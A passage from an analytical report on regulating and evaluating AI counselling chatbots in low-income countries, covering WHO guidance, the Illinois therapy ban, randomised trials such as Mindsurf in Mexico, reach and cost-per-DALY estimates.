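In January 2024, WHO published guidance on the use of large multimodal models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, in health care in general. WHO asks governments to assign a new or existing agency to assess and approve these models for use in health, and to ensure by law that they meet human rights standards, including privacy. When an organisation deploys a model on a large scale, independent auditors should examine it after release and publish their findings, broken down by type of user, such as by age or disability.

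WHO also asks governments to invest in public computing power and data sets, which developers could use if they follow ethical principles. This matters more in poorer countries, where a charity may have no affordable alternative to a foreign company's model. On liability, WHO recommends rules that make it easier for injured people to get compensation. The law could presume that the software caused the harm unless its maker shows otherwise, or a fund could pay victims without requiring proof of fault. Either would help the woman in Johannesburg. A fund would probably suit free services better, because a small charity that loses a large claim may close.

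Cho and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of LLM counselling and found that they rarely described how the systems aligned with WHO's or other international guidelines. The studies also seldom disclosed where their training data came from, which a regulator would need to know.

### Copying American bans on AI therapy

Illinois took a stricter approach in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative and supporting tasks, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or make treatment recommendations that they have not reviewed. Fines run up to US$10,000 per violation. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. Nevada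 also restricted AI therapy in 2025, while Utah set disclosure and data rules for mental health chatbots.

A health minister in a poorer country has a serious case for copying Illinois's ban. A ban is easy to enforce, because an inspector only has to check whether a licensed person is conducting the therapy. Judging whether a model is safe takes clinicians, engineers and many test conversations in each language, and SAHPRA, which is better equipped than most African regulators, has described how difficult this is. There was also little evidence on safety when Illinois acted. Cho and colleagues found no registered randomised trials and no independent validation in ordinary care in their review of studies up to May 2025. Trials have followed, including the one of the Mexican app, but few have tested LLM counsellors in poor countries.

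A ban also protects people who are less able to protect themselves. A user with limited English, no legal aid and no local company to sue has less protection from a bad product than a user in Chicago. Companies might choose to test products in countries where nobody will stop them. A government can also lift a ban when better evidence arrives, but it is hard to withdraw a service that a million people rely on.

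The argument against adopting a ban like Illinois's in low-income countries is that they have too few clinicians. Many people in Illinois can't afford a therapist or have to wait months for one, but the state does have therapists they could turn to instead. In most low-income countries, the same ban would usually leave people with no counselling at all.

Licensed staff also could not review everything the AI writes, so a rule requiring them to do so would in effect ban AI counselling. If the 288,000 AI users in the worked example have eight conversations each, and a professional spends ten minutes reviewing each conversation, the reviews take 384,000 hours a year. That is the contact time of 512 full-time staff, in a country with about 440 mental health specialists of all kinds.

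A law that reserves therapy for licensed professionals could also harm programmes that don't use AI. Read strictly, it would prohibit the counselling given by grandmothers in Zimbabwe and by Shamiri's young providers in Kenya. Shamiri reserves clinical psychologists and psychiatrists for severe or complex cases, according to Lilan and colleagues. Illinois's exemption for peer support might protect some of these programmes, but a government that copied the Illinois law would have to add a clear exemption for supervised lay counsellors.

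People could also turn to general-purpose chatbots, which their makers don't advertise as therapy and which such a law would barely affect. A ban would then close services with links to local care and leave people with software that has none. Nobody knows how many people in a given country would switch. A ban probably does more harm than good if most would. The case for a ban is much stronger if most would stop using AI for counselling, or if the banned products were no safer than a general chatbot. A government could learn a lot by surveying people about what they already use.

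On balance, countries with few clinicians should copy the ban on advertising software as a therapist, but not the requirement that a licensed person conduct every conversation. They could require each service to have a local legal entity, a named clinician with the power to stop it, and a tested way to reach users in danger. A regulator can check all three without understanding how an LLM works. It could then permit a first stage of, say, 3,000 users. If the operator followed up every user and none had a serious event, the true rate of such events would probably be below 1 in 1,000, and the regulator could let the service grow. A permit would not settle whether it is fair to offer poorer people software where richer people get a clinician.

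## What trials show about AI counselling and symptoms

A licensed service with a fluent model and a staffed helpline may still fail to reduce depression. People tend to look for a counselling app when they feel at their worst, so many of them would feel better two months later even without it. An operator that only compares its users' symptom scores before and after using the service will mistake this natural recovery for an effect of the service.

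A randomised trial avoids the mistake by offering the service to people chosen at random and comparing them with others who did not get it. STARS did well in such a trial, but its users also had weekly calls from a helper. Other trials have tested chatbots with no regular human contact.

### The Mexican trial

The largest of these trials in an LMIC appears to be that of Mindsurf, the Mexican app. Angelucci and colleagues recruited 1,964 women in April and May 2025. Each had a household income below about US$1,435 a month and scored at least 3 out of 12 on the PHQ-4, a four-question screen for depression and anxiety. The average participant was 38 and had one child, and 31% had seen a psychotherapist in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned 983 women to free use of the full app and 981 to a control group, which got access six months later.

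The women filled in surveys after one, two and six months. The main outcome was an index combining the PHQ-8, the GAD-7, a well-being scale and a stress scale. *Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fabregas and Vazquez, 2025), the trial's public registry entry, lists these four questionnaires as the main outcomes. The researchers analysed the results by intention to treat, counting every woman offered the app in the app group, even if she never opened it. This gives a smaller effect than the one on actual users. Planners need this figure, though, because a government can offer an app but can't make people use it. The Agency Fund, a philanthropic funder, paid for the work, and the researchers declare no financial ties to the company.

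Averaged over the three surveys, the index was 0.29 SD better in the app group than in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.25 to 0.34. The effect was 0.31 SD after one month, 0.32 after two and 0.25 after six, but these differences could be due to chance. Women with the app scored 1.6 points lower than the control group on the PHQ-8 (control average 11.8) and 1.0 point lower on the GAD-7 (control average 9.1). The table shows the share of women in each range of the PHQ-8.

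| Depression score (PHQ-8) | Control group | App group |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4, none | 9.4% | 16.0% |
| 5–9, mild | 27.8% | 33.5% |
| 10–14, moderate | 29.7% | 27.2% |
| 15–19, high | 23.0% | 15.8% |
| 20–24, severe | 10.0% | 7.5% |

About 50% of the app group had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of the control group. That is one fewer woman with depression of that severity for every eight offered the app. If the same held for the 288,000 AI users in the worked example, about 35,000 fewer of them would have depression that severe. For anxiety, the shares were 34% in the app group and 43% in the control group.

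Severe depression was 27% less common with the app and severe anxiety 14% less common. This is good evidence that the app did not make large numbers of women worse. It doesn't rule out harm to a few, because the overall rates could still fall if some women got worse after a bad conversation but more improved.

The app helped most when women started with moderate distress (0.42 SD). The effect was 0.28 SD for severe distress and 0.21 SD for mild distress, where scores had less room to fall. After three months, the researchers extended access for a random half of the app group. These women used the app more than the others but felt no better.

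### Doubts about the Mexican result

Women in the trial got either all of Mindsurf's features or none, so the researchers can't say how much of the improvement came from talking to the model. Women spent most of their time in the app on AI conversations and guided exercises, and their effects are hard to separate because the agent sends people to the exercises. A third group with the exercises but no agent would have helped to separate them.

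To protect privacy, the researchers did not see any conversations, so they don't know whether the agent kept to CBT or gave some women poor advice. Another team could build an LLM counsellor from the published description of Mindsurf and get one that behaves quite differently. The trial is therefore evidence for this app more than for LLM counsellors in general.

As in the STARS trial, participants scored their own symptoms and knew which group they were in. The researchers tested in several ways whether participants' wish to please them had inflated the effect. The effect was no larger among women who tended to give socially approved answers. Telling a random subset of participants what the researchers expected to find did not increase it either.

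These checks make it unlikely that a wish to please explains the results, but they don't rule out a placebo effect, in which a woman feels better because she expects the app to help. Six months seems long for a placebo effect to last, though. Waiting can also make a woman feel worse, since she may be disappointed if she wanted the app and did not get it.

The women all volunteered through advertisements and signed a pledge to take part in the surveys. The pledge probably helped keep response rates high, at 95% after one month and 82% after six, with no clear difference between the groups. But it may also have selected for conscientious women, who are more likely to do breathing exercises when an app suggests them. The trial included no men or teenagers.

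The researchers also sent a weekly WhatsApp message asking women to choose a happy, neutral or sad face. In the first week, women with the app were 10 percentage points more likely to choose the happy face, and by weeks four to six the gap was about 20 points. But the response rate was 9 points lower in the app group. If the women who stopped answering were the unhappy ones, these results would overstate the app's benefit.

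The researchers calculated Lee bounds to find out how much the difference in response rates could matter. This method removes people from the group that answered more often until the two response rates match. It is done once by removing the people with the happiest answers and once by removing those with the unhappiest, which gives the lowest and highest plausible effects.

Suppose 82% of the control group and 73% of the app group answer in a given week, and 30% of the control answers are happy. Removing the least happy 11% of the control answers, to match the app group's response rate, would raise that 30% to 34% and shrink a 20-point gap to 16. Missing answers on this scale could therefore explain some of the gap in mood but not most of it. These missing answers don't affect the main surveys.

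Before publishing, the researchers asked economists and mental health experts to forecast the result. The experts predicted an improvement of 0.13 SD after three weeks and 0.12 SD after eight, less than half of what the trial found. They forecast app use fairly accurately, so the gap must come from how much they expected the app to help. They may have been too pessimistic, but a single trial can also overestimate an effect, so a cautious planner might assume about 0.2 SD until another team repeats the result.

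### What the Friend trial tested

*The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (Spytska, 2025) reports a trial in Ukraine, also a middle-income country. The trial randomly assigned 104 women with anxiety disorders in active war zones to either daily use of a chatbot called Friend or an hour of psychotherapy with a human therapist three times a week. Anxiety fell by 30% with the chatbot and 45% with a therapist on the Hamilton scale, which a clinician fills in, and by 35% and 50% on the Beck inventory, which patients fill in themselves.

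The therapists did better on both scales, but nobody can tell from these figures how much the chatbot helped, because the trial had no untreated group. If anxiety would have fallen by 20% anyway as the women adapted, the chatbot accounts for only a third of the 30% fall in its group. If continued shelling would have made untreated women more anxious, the chatbot's effect was larger than 30%. The therapy was also far more intensive than any public service in a poor country could provide. By the second week, a woman in that group had received more hours of counselling than a full Friendship Bench course provides.

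It is also unclear what software the women used. Spytska calls Friend AI-powered, but *Preventing common mental health problems in war-affected populations* (Frankova and Sijbrandij, 2025), co-written by one of the people behind a Ukrainian chatbot of that name, describes that chatbot as a "non-AI decision-tree" program on Telegram. It offers up to half an hour of psychological first aid in the hours and months after a traumatic event, and more than 100,000 people have used it. In ECNP's *Chatbot for trauma* (2022), another of its developers says that the team launched it within a day of Russia's invasion because they had already written a script, and that it could put a distressed person in touch with a specialist for a free consultation.

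The simplest explanation is that Spytska tested the rule-based chatbot and called it AI, though she may have tested a later version with AI or a different program with the same name. If she did test the rule-based chatbot, the women were using half an hour of first aid as daily treatment for an anxiety disorder, which would help explain why it did less well than a therapist. Until someone confirms which program the women used, the trial should not count as evidence for or against LLM counsellors.

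The developers' own evaluations don't establish whether AI counselling reduces symptoms. Frankova and Sijbrandij report that stress fell by a medium to large amount among 817 users, but their study had no control group, and stress often falls on its own within an hour of a fright.

### Trials in Malawi and China

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 1,301 participants. Four of the trials, with 881 participants, were in Malawi or China. The table shows how they differed.

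| Country | People analysed | Source of the chatbot's replies | Compared with | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi | 487 adults | Prepared replies | Waiting list | 8 weeks |
| China | 247 adults | Generated by a model | Waiting list | 3 weeks |
| China | 84 students | Generated by a model | E-book | 1 week |
| China | 63 students | Prepared replies | E-book | 16 weeks |

The chatbot tested in Malawi, the only low-income country on the list, was not an LLM counsellor. The analysis covers 201 people in the chatbot group and 286 on the waiting list. The researchers may have assigned more people to the waiting list, or more chatbot users may have dropped out. This is worth checking before relying on the trial, because people who drop out are often those whom a service has not helped.

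Yuan and colleagues report that the generative chatbot reduced depression more than an e-book did in the trial with 84 students, and that the benefit lasted. But the chatbot course took only one week, while the PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks. Students who answered right after the course were partly describing how they had felt before it began, so the follow-up a month later is more informative.

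India, Pakistan and Nigeria appear to have no published randomised trials of an LLM counsellor working alone, so planners there have to rely on results from Mexico and from richer countries.

### Therabot, Kai and Wysa in high-income countries

Therabot is a generative chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that in a four-week trial with 210 adults, symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating fell more with Therabot than on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, PHQ-9 scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Angelucci and colleagues cite a benefit of 1.5 points, but the trial's published figures show a benefit of 3.5.

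That is about twice the average effect in Mexico, probably in part because Therabot's users were more ill at the start. Mexican women who began with moderate distress improved by 2.6 points more than the control group, which is much closer to Therabot's result. The Therabot trial also lasted only four weeks, and the team that built the chatbot ran it.

The biggest trial in a rich country was in Israel, where Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*) assigned 995 distressed university students to an AI counsellor called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, students with Kai scored 2.15 points lower on the GAD-7 anxiety scale than those on the waiting list and 2.17 points lower than those in group therapy. On the PHQ-9 depression scale, they scored 1.99 points lower than the waiting list. Well-being improved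 most with Kai, but post-traumatic stress symptoms did not differ between the three groups.

The two GAD-7 figures are almost the same, so group therapy reduced anxiety no more than waiting did. Kai therefore did better than an unsuccessful treatment, which doesn't show that it is better than human therapists in general. Group therapy likely failed because each student had little time to speak. According to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), each group of 20 students met a psychologist for 90 minutes a week, or four and a half minutes per student if they shared the time equally. The students were also living through a war, and a weekly meeting may not have been enough.

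The groups differed more strikingly in recovery rates. Among students who began with clinical anxiety, 57.9% of the Kai group fell below the threshold, compared with 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waiting list, according to HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*. An average difference of about two points can produce such a gap only if many students started just above the threshold. The low recovery rate on the waiting list is also surprising, since people who join a trial at a bad moment usually improve somewhat. The gap was smaller for depression. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, which seems to cover the same students, gives recovery rates of 46.5% with Kai and 26.4% in group therapy.

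Shoshani, who led the trial, is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company that makes the chatbot. The registry entry describes the study as self-funded, but she still has an interest in the result. The entry lists six main outcomes, while the published article lists five, leaving out substance use. The researchers registered the trial in May 2025, after the 1 April start date given in the article. None of this shows that the result is wrong, but an independent team should repeat the trial before a government relies on it.

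Students received course credit for taking part, which may have encouraged them to keep using Kai, and 61% were still active at week 12. The researchers excluded anyone with active suicidal thoughts, a severe disorder or current treatment. Kai has a human support team on call day and night, according to a press release on EurekAlert!, so a service without one might not get the same result. Dolan (2026) adds in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* that many students had stopped responding by the three-month follow-up, and that those with Kai became less likely to say they would seek therapy.

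Students who felt a stronger bond with Kai sent more messages and improved more. Shoshani and colleagues treat this bond as part of how Kai helps, but students who were getting better for other reasons may also have come to like it more, so only the comparison between the randomly assigned groups shows Kai's effect.

Results are less impressive among ordinary patients. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial of Wysa, a mental health chatbot, with people in London waiting for talking therapy from the National Health Service. The researchers invited 625 patients, of whom 99 agreed and 76 entered the trial. Over 12 weeks, depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it.

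Thirty of the 76 patients did not finish, so the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. It does show how much a control group matters, because without one Wysa's operator could have reported that patients improved by 2.6 points.

### Pooled results

Most single trials are too small to give a clear answer. Angelucci and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which the median trial of an AI mental health tool had 148 participants and lasted four weeks. With 74 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.32 SD either side of the result, so a measured effect of 0.30 SD is compatible with anything from no benefit to a fairly large one. Reviewers therefore pool many trials. The next table gives their estimates in SD, where higher numbers mean a larger benefit.

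| Review | Trials | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, CBT chatbots for adults | 10 | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
| A review with 3,477 participants, as reported in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* | 18 | 0.26 (0.17 to 0.34) | 0.19 (0.09 to 0.29) |
| *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (2025), adolescents and young adults | 18 | Not shown | 0.37 (0.17 to 0.58) |

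The benefit for depression is fairly consistent, at roughly 0.25 to 0.4 SD. Estimates for anxiety range from zero to 0.37 SD, partly because results differ between trials. In the review of adolescents and young adults, about 87% of the variation between the anxiety results reflects real differences between the trials rather than chance. The average of such different results is a poor guide to what any one chatbot would do.

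Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, point out that earlier reviews often mixed different age groups, kinds of chatbot and control groups. This is a particular problem for anyone choosing between an LLM and a rule-based chatbot. In eight of the ten trials that Yuan and colleagues pooled, the chatbot picked its replies from a prepared set, and only two chatbots, both in China, generated their own. Pooled results for "AI chatbots" are therefore mostly results for software that is closer to a rule-based chatbot than to Therabot.

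That review does not include the trials of Mindsurf, Therabot and Kai, although Yuan and colleagues searched again in August 2026. All three trials found benefits, and together they have more than twice as many participants as the review's ten trials. Adding them would strengthen the case for generative chatbots and would probably change the finding that chatbots do not reduce anxiety, since all three chatbots reduced it.

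These trials can't show that an LLM works better than a script because none of them compared the two. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* found a small and uncertain advantage for rule-based chatbots, but that didn't come from a direct comparison either. To find out which works better, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a scripted or an LLM version of the same lessons.

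That review's averages are best read with caution. The effect on anxiety was 0.55 SD in trials with a low risk of bias and 0.22 SD in those with a high risk. This is odd, because trials with a high risk of bias usually exaggerate benefits. The pattern may come from a handful of small, well-run trials whose participants were more ill.

### How the control group changes the result

Nearly all the encouraging results come from comparisons with a waiting list, which tends to make a treatment look better. People who know that help will come in three months may put off looking for it elsewhere, and disappointment may lead them to rate their symptoms more harshly. People who got the chatbot expect to improve and watch for signs of it. The pooled trials fit this explanation. Chatbots reduced anxiety by 0.28 SD compared with passive control groups, such as waiting lists, and by 0.18 SD compared with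 groups that received something else, though this difference too could be due to chance.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how much the choice can matter. In every row, the same chatbot lowers its users' PHQ-9 scores by 4 points on average, and the SD is 5 points.

| Control group | Average fall in the control group | Effect of the chatbot | What the comparison tells a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
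| Waiting list | 2.0 points | 0.40 SD | Whether the chatbot is better than a promise of help later |
| Usual care at a clinic | 2.5 points | 0.30 SD | Whether it improves on what people get now |
| Self-help book or general chatbot | 3.0 points | 0.20 SD | Whether it adds anything to what people can easily get |
| Lay counsellor | 4.5 points | −0.10 SD | Whether it can do a counsellor's job |

A company that wanted a favourable result would choose the waiting list in the first row. There is a case for using one in an LMIC, because most people there would realistically get no treatment otherwise. But usual care is a fairer comparison, because people who go untreated outside a trial have not been told to wait for an app. Researchers can still offer the control group the service at the end of the trial, as long as they don't discourage people from seeking other help in the meantime.

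General chatbots are becoming the most important comparison. The women on the waiting list in Mexico could use ChatGPT, and some probably did. If a free chatbot works as well as a special counselling service, a ministry has little reason to pay for the service except for its safety checks and links to local care.

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, used this design in a three-week pilot. They assigned English-speaking adults to a generative therapy chatbot, nine conversations with ChatGPT, or questionnaires only. With 44 people in the therapy chatbot group and 60 in the ChatGPT group, the pilot was likely to detect a difference between them only if it was about 0.56 SD or more, which is larger than most chatbots achieve against a waiting list. The design is worth repeating with more people.

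### A trial against lay counsellors

No trial has yet tested the worked example's assumption that a course of AI conversations is equal to eight sessions with a counsellor. Angelucci and colleagues note that short group courses led by lay people improved mental health by 0.2 to 0.4 SD among women in Mexico and India, about as much as their app did. The comparison is indirect because the women, control groups and countries differed. In Ukraine, therapists clearly did better than the chatbot, but they were not lay counsellors and the chatbot was probably scripted.

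A direct trial would randomly assign people to an LLM counsellor, trained lay counsellors or usual care. The usual-care group is necessary because the AI and the lay counsellors could produce equal results without either helping. The Israeli researchers could tell that group therapy had failed to reduce anxiety only because they also had a waiting list.

The researchers would first have to decide how much worse the AI could be and still be acceptable. Suppose they choose 0.2 SD. If the AI and the counsellors are in fact equally good, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of showing that the AI falls within this margin is

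2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are standard for a 95% confidence interval and an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If 18% of participants drop out, as in Mexico at six months, the researchers should recruit 478 people for each group, or about 1,430 in all, which is fewer than the Mexican trial enrolled. At six sessions each, the counselling group would need 2,868 sessions, roughly a year's work for three full-time counsellors. It would be better to spread the work over 20 or more part-time counsellors, so that the result does not depend on the skill of only three people. The researchers should also recruit somewhat more clients, because those who share a counsellor tend to have similar results.

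Interviewers who don't know which group a person is in should collect the scores by phone, including from people who have stopped using the service. Six months of follow-up would show whether the benefits last. The trial should also record suicide attempts and other serious events, although 478 people are too few to measure rare harms.

If the AI did as well as the counsellors within the margin, a ministry could use it for mild and moderate cases and send its counsellors to people who need them more. If the counsellors did better by 0.3 SD or more, replacing them with the AI would make patients worse off, but the AI would still be worth offering where there are no counsellors, provided it did better than usual care. If neither group improved more than the usual-care group, the problem would lie in the lessons, the training or the way the programme chose its clients, and the ministry should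 fix that before expanding either service.

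## Who is reached and what it costs

A counselling service can reduce symptoms in a trial and still help few people, because most of those in need may never hear of it, sign up or use it. Operators tend to publish the number of downloads or messages, but these are poor measures of how many people got better. Counting the people who reach each of these steps is more useful because it shows where most of them drop out.

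### From people in need to people who benefit

Angelucci and colleagues recorded the numbers at every step of the Mexican trial.

| Step | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Saw an advertisement | 825,727 | |
| Clicked on it | 31,259 | 3.8% of those who saw it |
| Completed the screening survey | 6,690 | 21% of those who clicked |
| Were eligible | 2,923 | 44% of those screened |
| Completed the longer survey two days later | 2,184 | 75% of those eligible |
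| Signed the pledge and enrolled | 1,964 | 90% of those who completed it |
| Got the app at once | 983 | Half of those enrolled, by design |
| Downloaded it | About 855 | 87% of the 983 |
| Used it in week 1 | About 806 | 82% of the 983 |
| Used it in week 8 | About 354 | 36% of the 983 |
| Used it in week 26 | About 98 | 10% of the 983 |

Moderate or worse depression was 12 percentage points less common in the app group, so about 118 fewer of the 983 women had it than would have without the app.

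The advertisements invited people to join a university study and did not mention an app. Participants received US$15. An open service would lose fewer people to surveys and eligibility rules, but it would not pay anyone to join.

Even so, the trial's recruitment figures show the limits of online advertising. The trial enrolled one woman for every 420 people who saw an advertisement. If all 20 million adults in the worked example saw one, that rate would bring in about 48,000 users. The figure would rise to 162,000 if it included everyone who completed the screening survey, eligible or not, but that is still well short of the 288,000 in the plan. A government would have to repeat the campaign over several years or find users through other channels, such as clinics, radio and community health workers.

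If the government managed to offer the app to 288,000 people, then at the Mexican rates 236,000 would use it in the first week and 104,000 in the eighth. About 35,000 fewer people would have moderate or worse depression, which is 2% of the 1.6 million with depression or anxiety. Many others would improve by a few points without crossing that threshold. The 288,000 figure would be correct, but an operator who published it alone would give a misleading picture of what the service achieved.

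### Why the benefit lasted when use did not

Women in the app group were still doing better than the control group after six months, despite the fall from 82% to 10%. Part of that fall happened because half of them lost access to everything but the mood diary after three months.

Angelucci and colleagues think that women learned useful habits in the first weeks and no longer needed the app. CBT is supposed to work this way, and ordinary courses also end after a few months. At six months, women who had been offered the app did breathing exercises on 3.0 days a week, compared with 2.6 in the control group, and kept to a sleep routine on 2.4 days, compared with 2.0. The effect on writing about their feelings, which the app's diary encourages, faded much more, from 0.84 extra days a week after two months to 0.26 after six.

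The researchers also estimate that better sleep and healthier behaviour account for 34% to 48% of the improvement in mental health. This estimate is less convincing. People sleep better when they feel less depressed, so the effect may run the other way. The sleep and mental health indices also share a question from the PHQ-8, which accounts for some of the link between them.

The experiment with longer access is better evidence. A random half of the app group kept the full app for six months, while the other half lost it after three. Those who kept it used it for 242 minutes in total, 39% more than the other half's 174. At six months, their mental health index was 0.03 SD worse than the other half's (95% confidence interval from 0.16 SD worse to 0.10 SD better), so any added benefit from longer access was probably small.

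The experiment varied access only after the third month, so it can't show how much use a woman needs at the start. Women who used the app a lot in the first month seem to have gained little more than light users, but the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy or light use. A four-week course would be worth testing against a three-month one.

Falling use alone is therefore no reason for an operator to close a service. Angelucci and colleagues point out that a company selling monthly subscriptions earns little from users who learn what they need in the first few weeks. This gives the company a reason to keep them talking, which is risky for people prone to dependence. A ministry that paid a fixed price per course would remove that reason.

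### People without a smartphone, data, literacy or privacy

The Mexican recruits were all online already, and 63% had some tertiary education. In poorer countries, many of the people with the least access to a clinician also have the least access to an app. GSMA, the mobile operators' association, reports in *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026) that 810 million women and 595 million men in LMICs do not use mobile internet. According to TelecomLead's *GSMA Report*, 65% of women and 74% of men in these countries do use it.

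Women are 13% less likely than men to own a smartphone, so 210 million fewer women than men own one. The gap for mobile phones of any kind is smaller, at 7% in GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026). A service that works by ordinary phone call would therefore exclude fewer women than one that uses WhatsApp or another app.

The gender gap in mobile internet use is widest in sub-Saharan Africa (26%) and South Asia (25%), and two to three times wider in rural areas than in cities. The main obstacles are handset prices and a lack of literacy and digital skills. Women who are already online worry most about safety, then about the cost of data. GSMA found that almost as many women as men know about mobile internet, so publicity alone will not close the gap.

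These figures include people who use mobile internet but can't use it in private. A woman whose husband reads her messages counts as connected, but she can't safely write about him to a chatbot. The figures therefore overstate how many people could use an AI counsellor. Operators can ask at registration whether anyone else uses the phone, and offer people who share one a voice line or a visit from a lay counsellor.

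In the worked example, if 70% of the 1.6 million people with depression or anxiety use mobile internet, 1.12 million could use the app. If 38% of them think they need treatment, which is the average in the WHO surveys, about 426,000 remain. To reach 288,000 users, the service would have to sign up about two thirds of that group. A low-income country would probably have a smaller share of people online, so the assumption that 60% of the treatment target would use AI looks optimistic.

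### A chatbot for very poor Rwandans

In a pilot in rural Rwanda between November 2025 and April 2026, the charity GiveDirectly gave a chatbot to people in extreme poverty who were receiving its one-time transfers of about US$1,000. The chatbot ran on ChatGPT through WhatsApp, and recipients could ask it about anything. GiveDirectly's *The robots work at night* (2026) reports 21,169 interactions from 832 people, or about one a week each, counting voice notes, photos and menu taps.

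The charity expected questions about its programme and about business, and got many, but recipients also asked about family and neighbours. One wrote, "I have conflicts with the person I married." Another asked how many neighbours to be cautious about. In these close-knit villages, people seem to have trusted the chatbot partly because it was not a person who might judge them or gossip.

One recipient said in a focus group that the robots work at night. GiveDirectly's forum post, *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts*, also stresses that use rose late in the evening. The hourly chart highlights 11 a.m. and 3 p.m. as well as 9 p.m., so people also used the chatbot during the working day. In Mexico, 37% of sessions began between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m. In both countries, people wanted help when clinics are closed.

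The chatbot's Kinyarwanda was poor. People who read little depend on voice notes, but its voice features were slow and unreliable. LLMs did well in Kinyarwanda in the earlier Rwandan test, but that test used corrected text. The model also had much less information about villages than about Kigali, the capital. A counselling chatbot with the same weakness might refer a villager to a support group that meets a day's journey away.

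The pilot is good evidence of demand, but it can't show what share of people would use such a chatbot. The blog post reports 832 users, while the forum post reports that GiveDirectly offered the chatbot to 832 recipients. Both can be true only if all 832 recipients used it. GiveDirectly told a commenter that many people did not have a smartphone until the pilot began, and a service that had to provide phones would cost far more than one that provided only software.

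GiveDirectly did not measure health outcomes. It is now comparing prompts, and will then compare cash alone with cash plus the chatbot on economic outcomes. It says it won't expand the chatbot unless those outcomes improve meaningfully. Adding the PHQ-9 to the surveys would be useful and cheap.

Recipients agreed that staff might review their conversations. If a recipient mentions self-harm or abuse, the chatbot tells them to ring the charity's call centre, and staff can also ring them. Few counselling start-ups have a call centre whose staff already know the users. One commenter on the forum wondered whether a small number of human agents in Kigali could answer practical questions for surprisingly little money, but GiveDirectly's planned comparison does not include that option.

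### The chatbots people already use

General chatbots almost certainly provide emotional support to more people than AI programs run by charities or health ministries do. GiveDirectly cites research by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, finding that millions of people ask Claude for guidance on health, careers, relationships and money, often because they can't easily reach or afford a professional. By comparison, the Mexican trial gave an app to fewer than 1,000 women in its first six months.

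A company's records can't show what share of people in India, Nigeria, Kenya or Brazil use chatbots in this way, because the company sees only its own users and doesn't know which of them are depressed. Governments need household surveys that ask whether people have talked to a chatbot about feeling sad or worried in the past month, in which language, and whom they would have told otherwise. The surveys should ask separately about practical advice, since someone who wants help with a job application isn't looking for counselling.

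The answers would change the calculation of reach. If 60,000 of the 288,000 users in the worked example would otherwise have talked to a general chatbot, the service would bring AI counselling to 228,000 new people. For the other 60,000, it would add only what it does better than the chatbot, such as offering a tested way to reach a human.

A reader of the forum post asked why Rwandan recipients didn't use a free commercial chatbot. GiveDirectly answered that digital literacy was low, many recipients had lacked smartphones, and free services supported few local languages, especially in voice notes. Unplanned use of such chatbots is therefore likely to be highest among city dwellers who write in a major language. A public service will add most if it concentrates on people outside this group, who are also the most expensive to reach.

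### The cost per year of healthy life

Mindsurf sells mainly to institutions, at roughly US$1 per user per month for large numbers of users, so six months cost US$6. To compare this with other uses of the money, economists count disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), where one DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. A year of illness counts as part of a DALY, according to a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). Angelucci and colleagues give moderate depression a weight of 0.396. Their calculation, per woman offered the app, is

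0.12 fewer cases × 0.5 years × 0.396 = 0.0238 DALYs averted

At US$6 per woman, that comes to about US$252 per DALY.

This calculation assumes that a woman who drops below the depression threshold becomes perfectly healthy, but the Friendship Bench data suggest that some disability remains. *Economic threshold analysis of delivering a task-sharing treatment for common mental disorders* (Healey, Verhey and colleagues, 2021) used disability weights of 0.41 for Zimbabweans with depression or anxiety and 0.15 for those who had recovered. If the Mexican women gained only the difference, 0.26, the cost would be US$385 per DALY.

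On the other hand, Angelucci and colleagues leave out relief from anxiety, smaller improvements in depression and any benefit after six months. They also count the cost of six months of access, although women who had the full app for three months did about as well. Three months of access would cost a ministry US$3 per user, or about US$126 per DALY using the original weight.

The researchers then value each DALY at US$100,000, which makes the benefits 396 times the cost. They take this value from Open Philanthropy, an American funder that adopted it in 2021 as a rough judgement for comparing grants. It is based on what a dollar is worth to someone earning US$50,000 a year, so it is not a price that Mexico would pay for health. Mexico's GDP per head was US$14,186 in 2024, according to the World Bank's *Mexico* data page. If a DALY is valued at one year of GDP per head, the benefits are US$337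 per woman and the ratio falls to 56.

Even a ratio of 396 would fall below the minimum for health grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the funder whose value the researchers borrowed. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) puts that minimum at about 1,000, or one year of healthy life for US$100.

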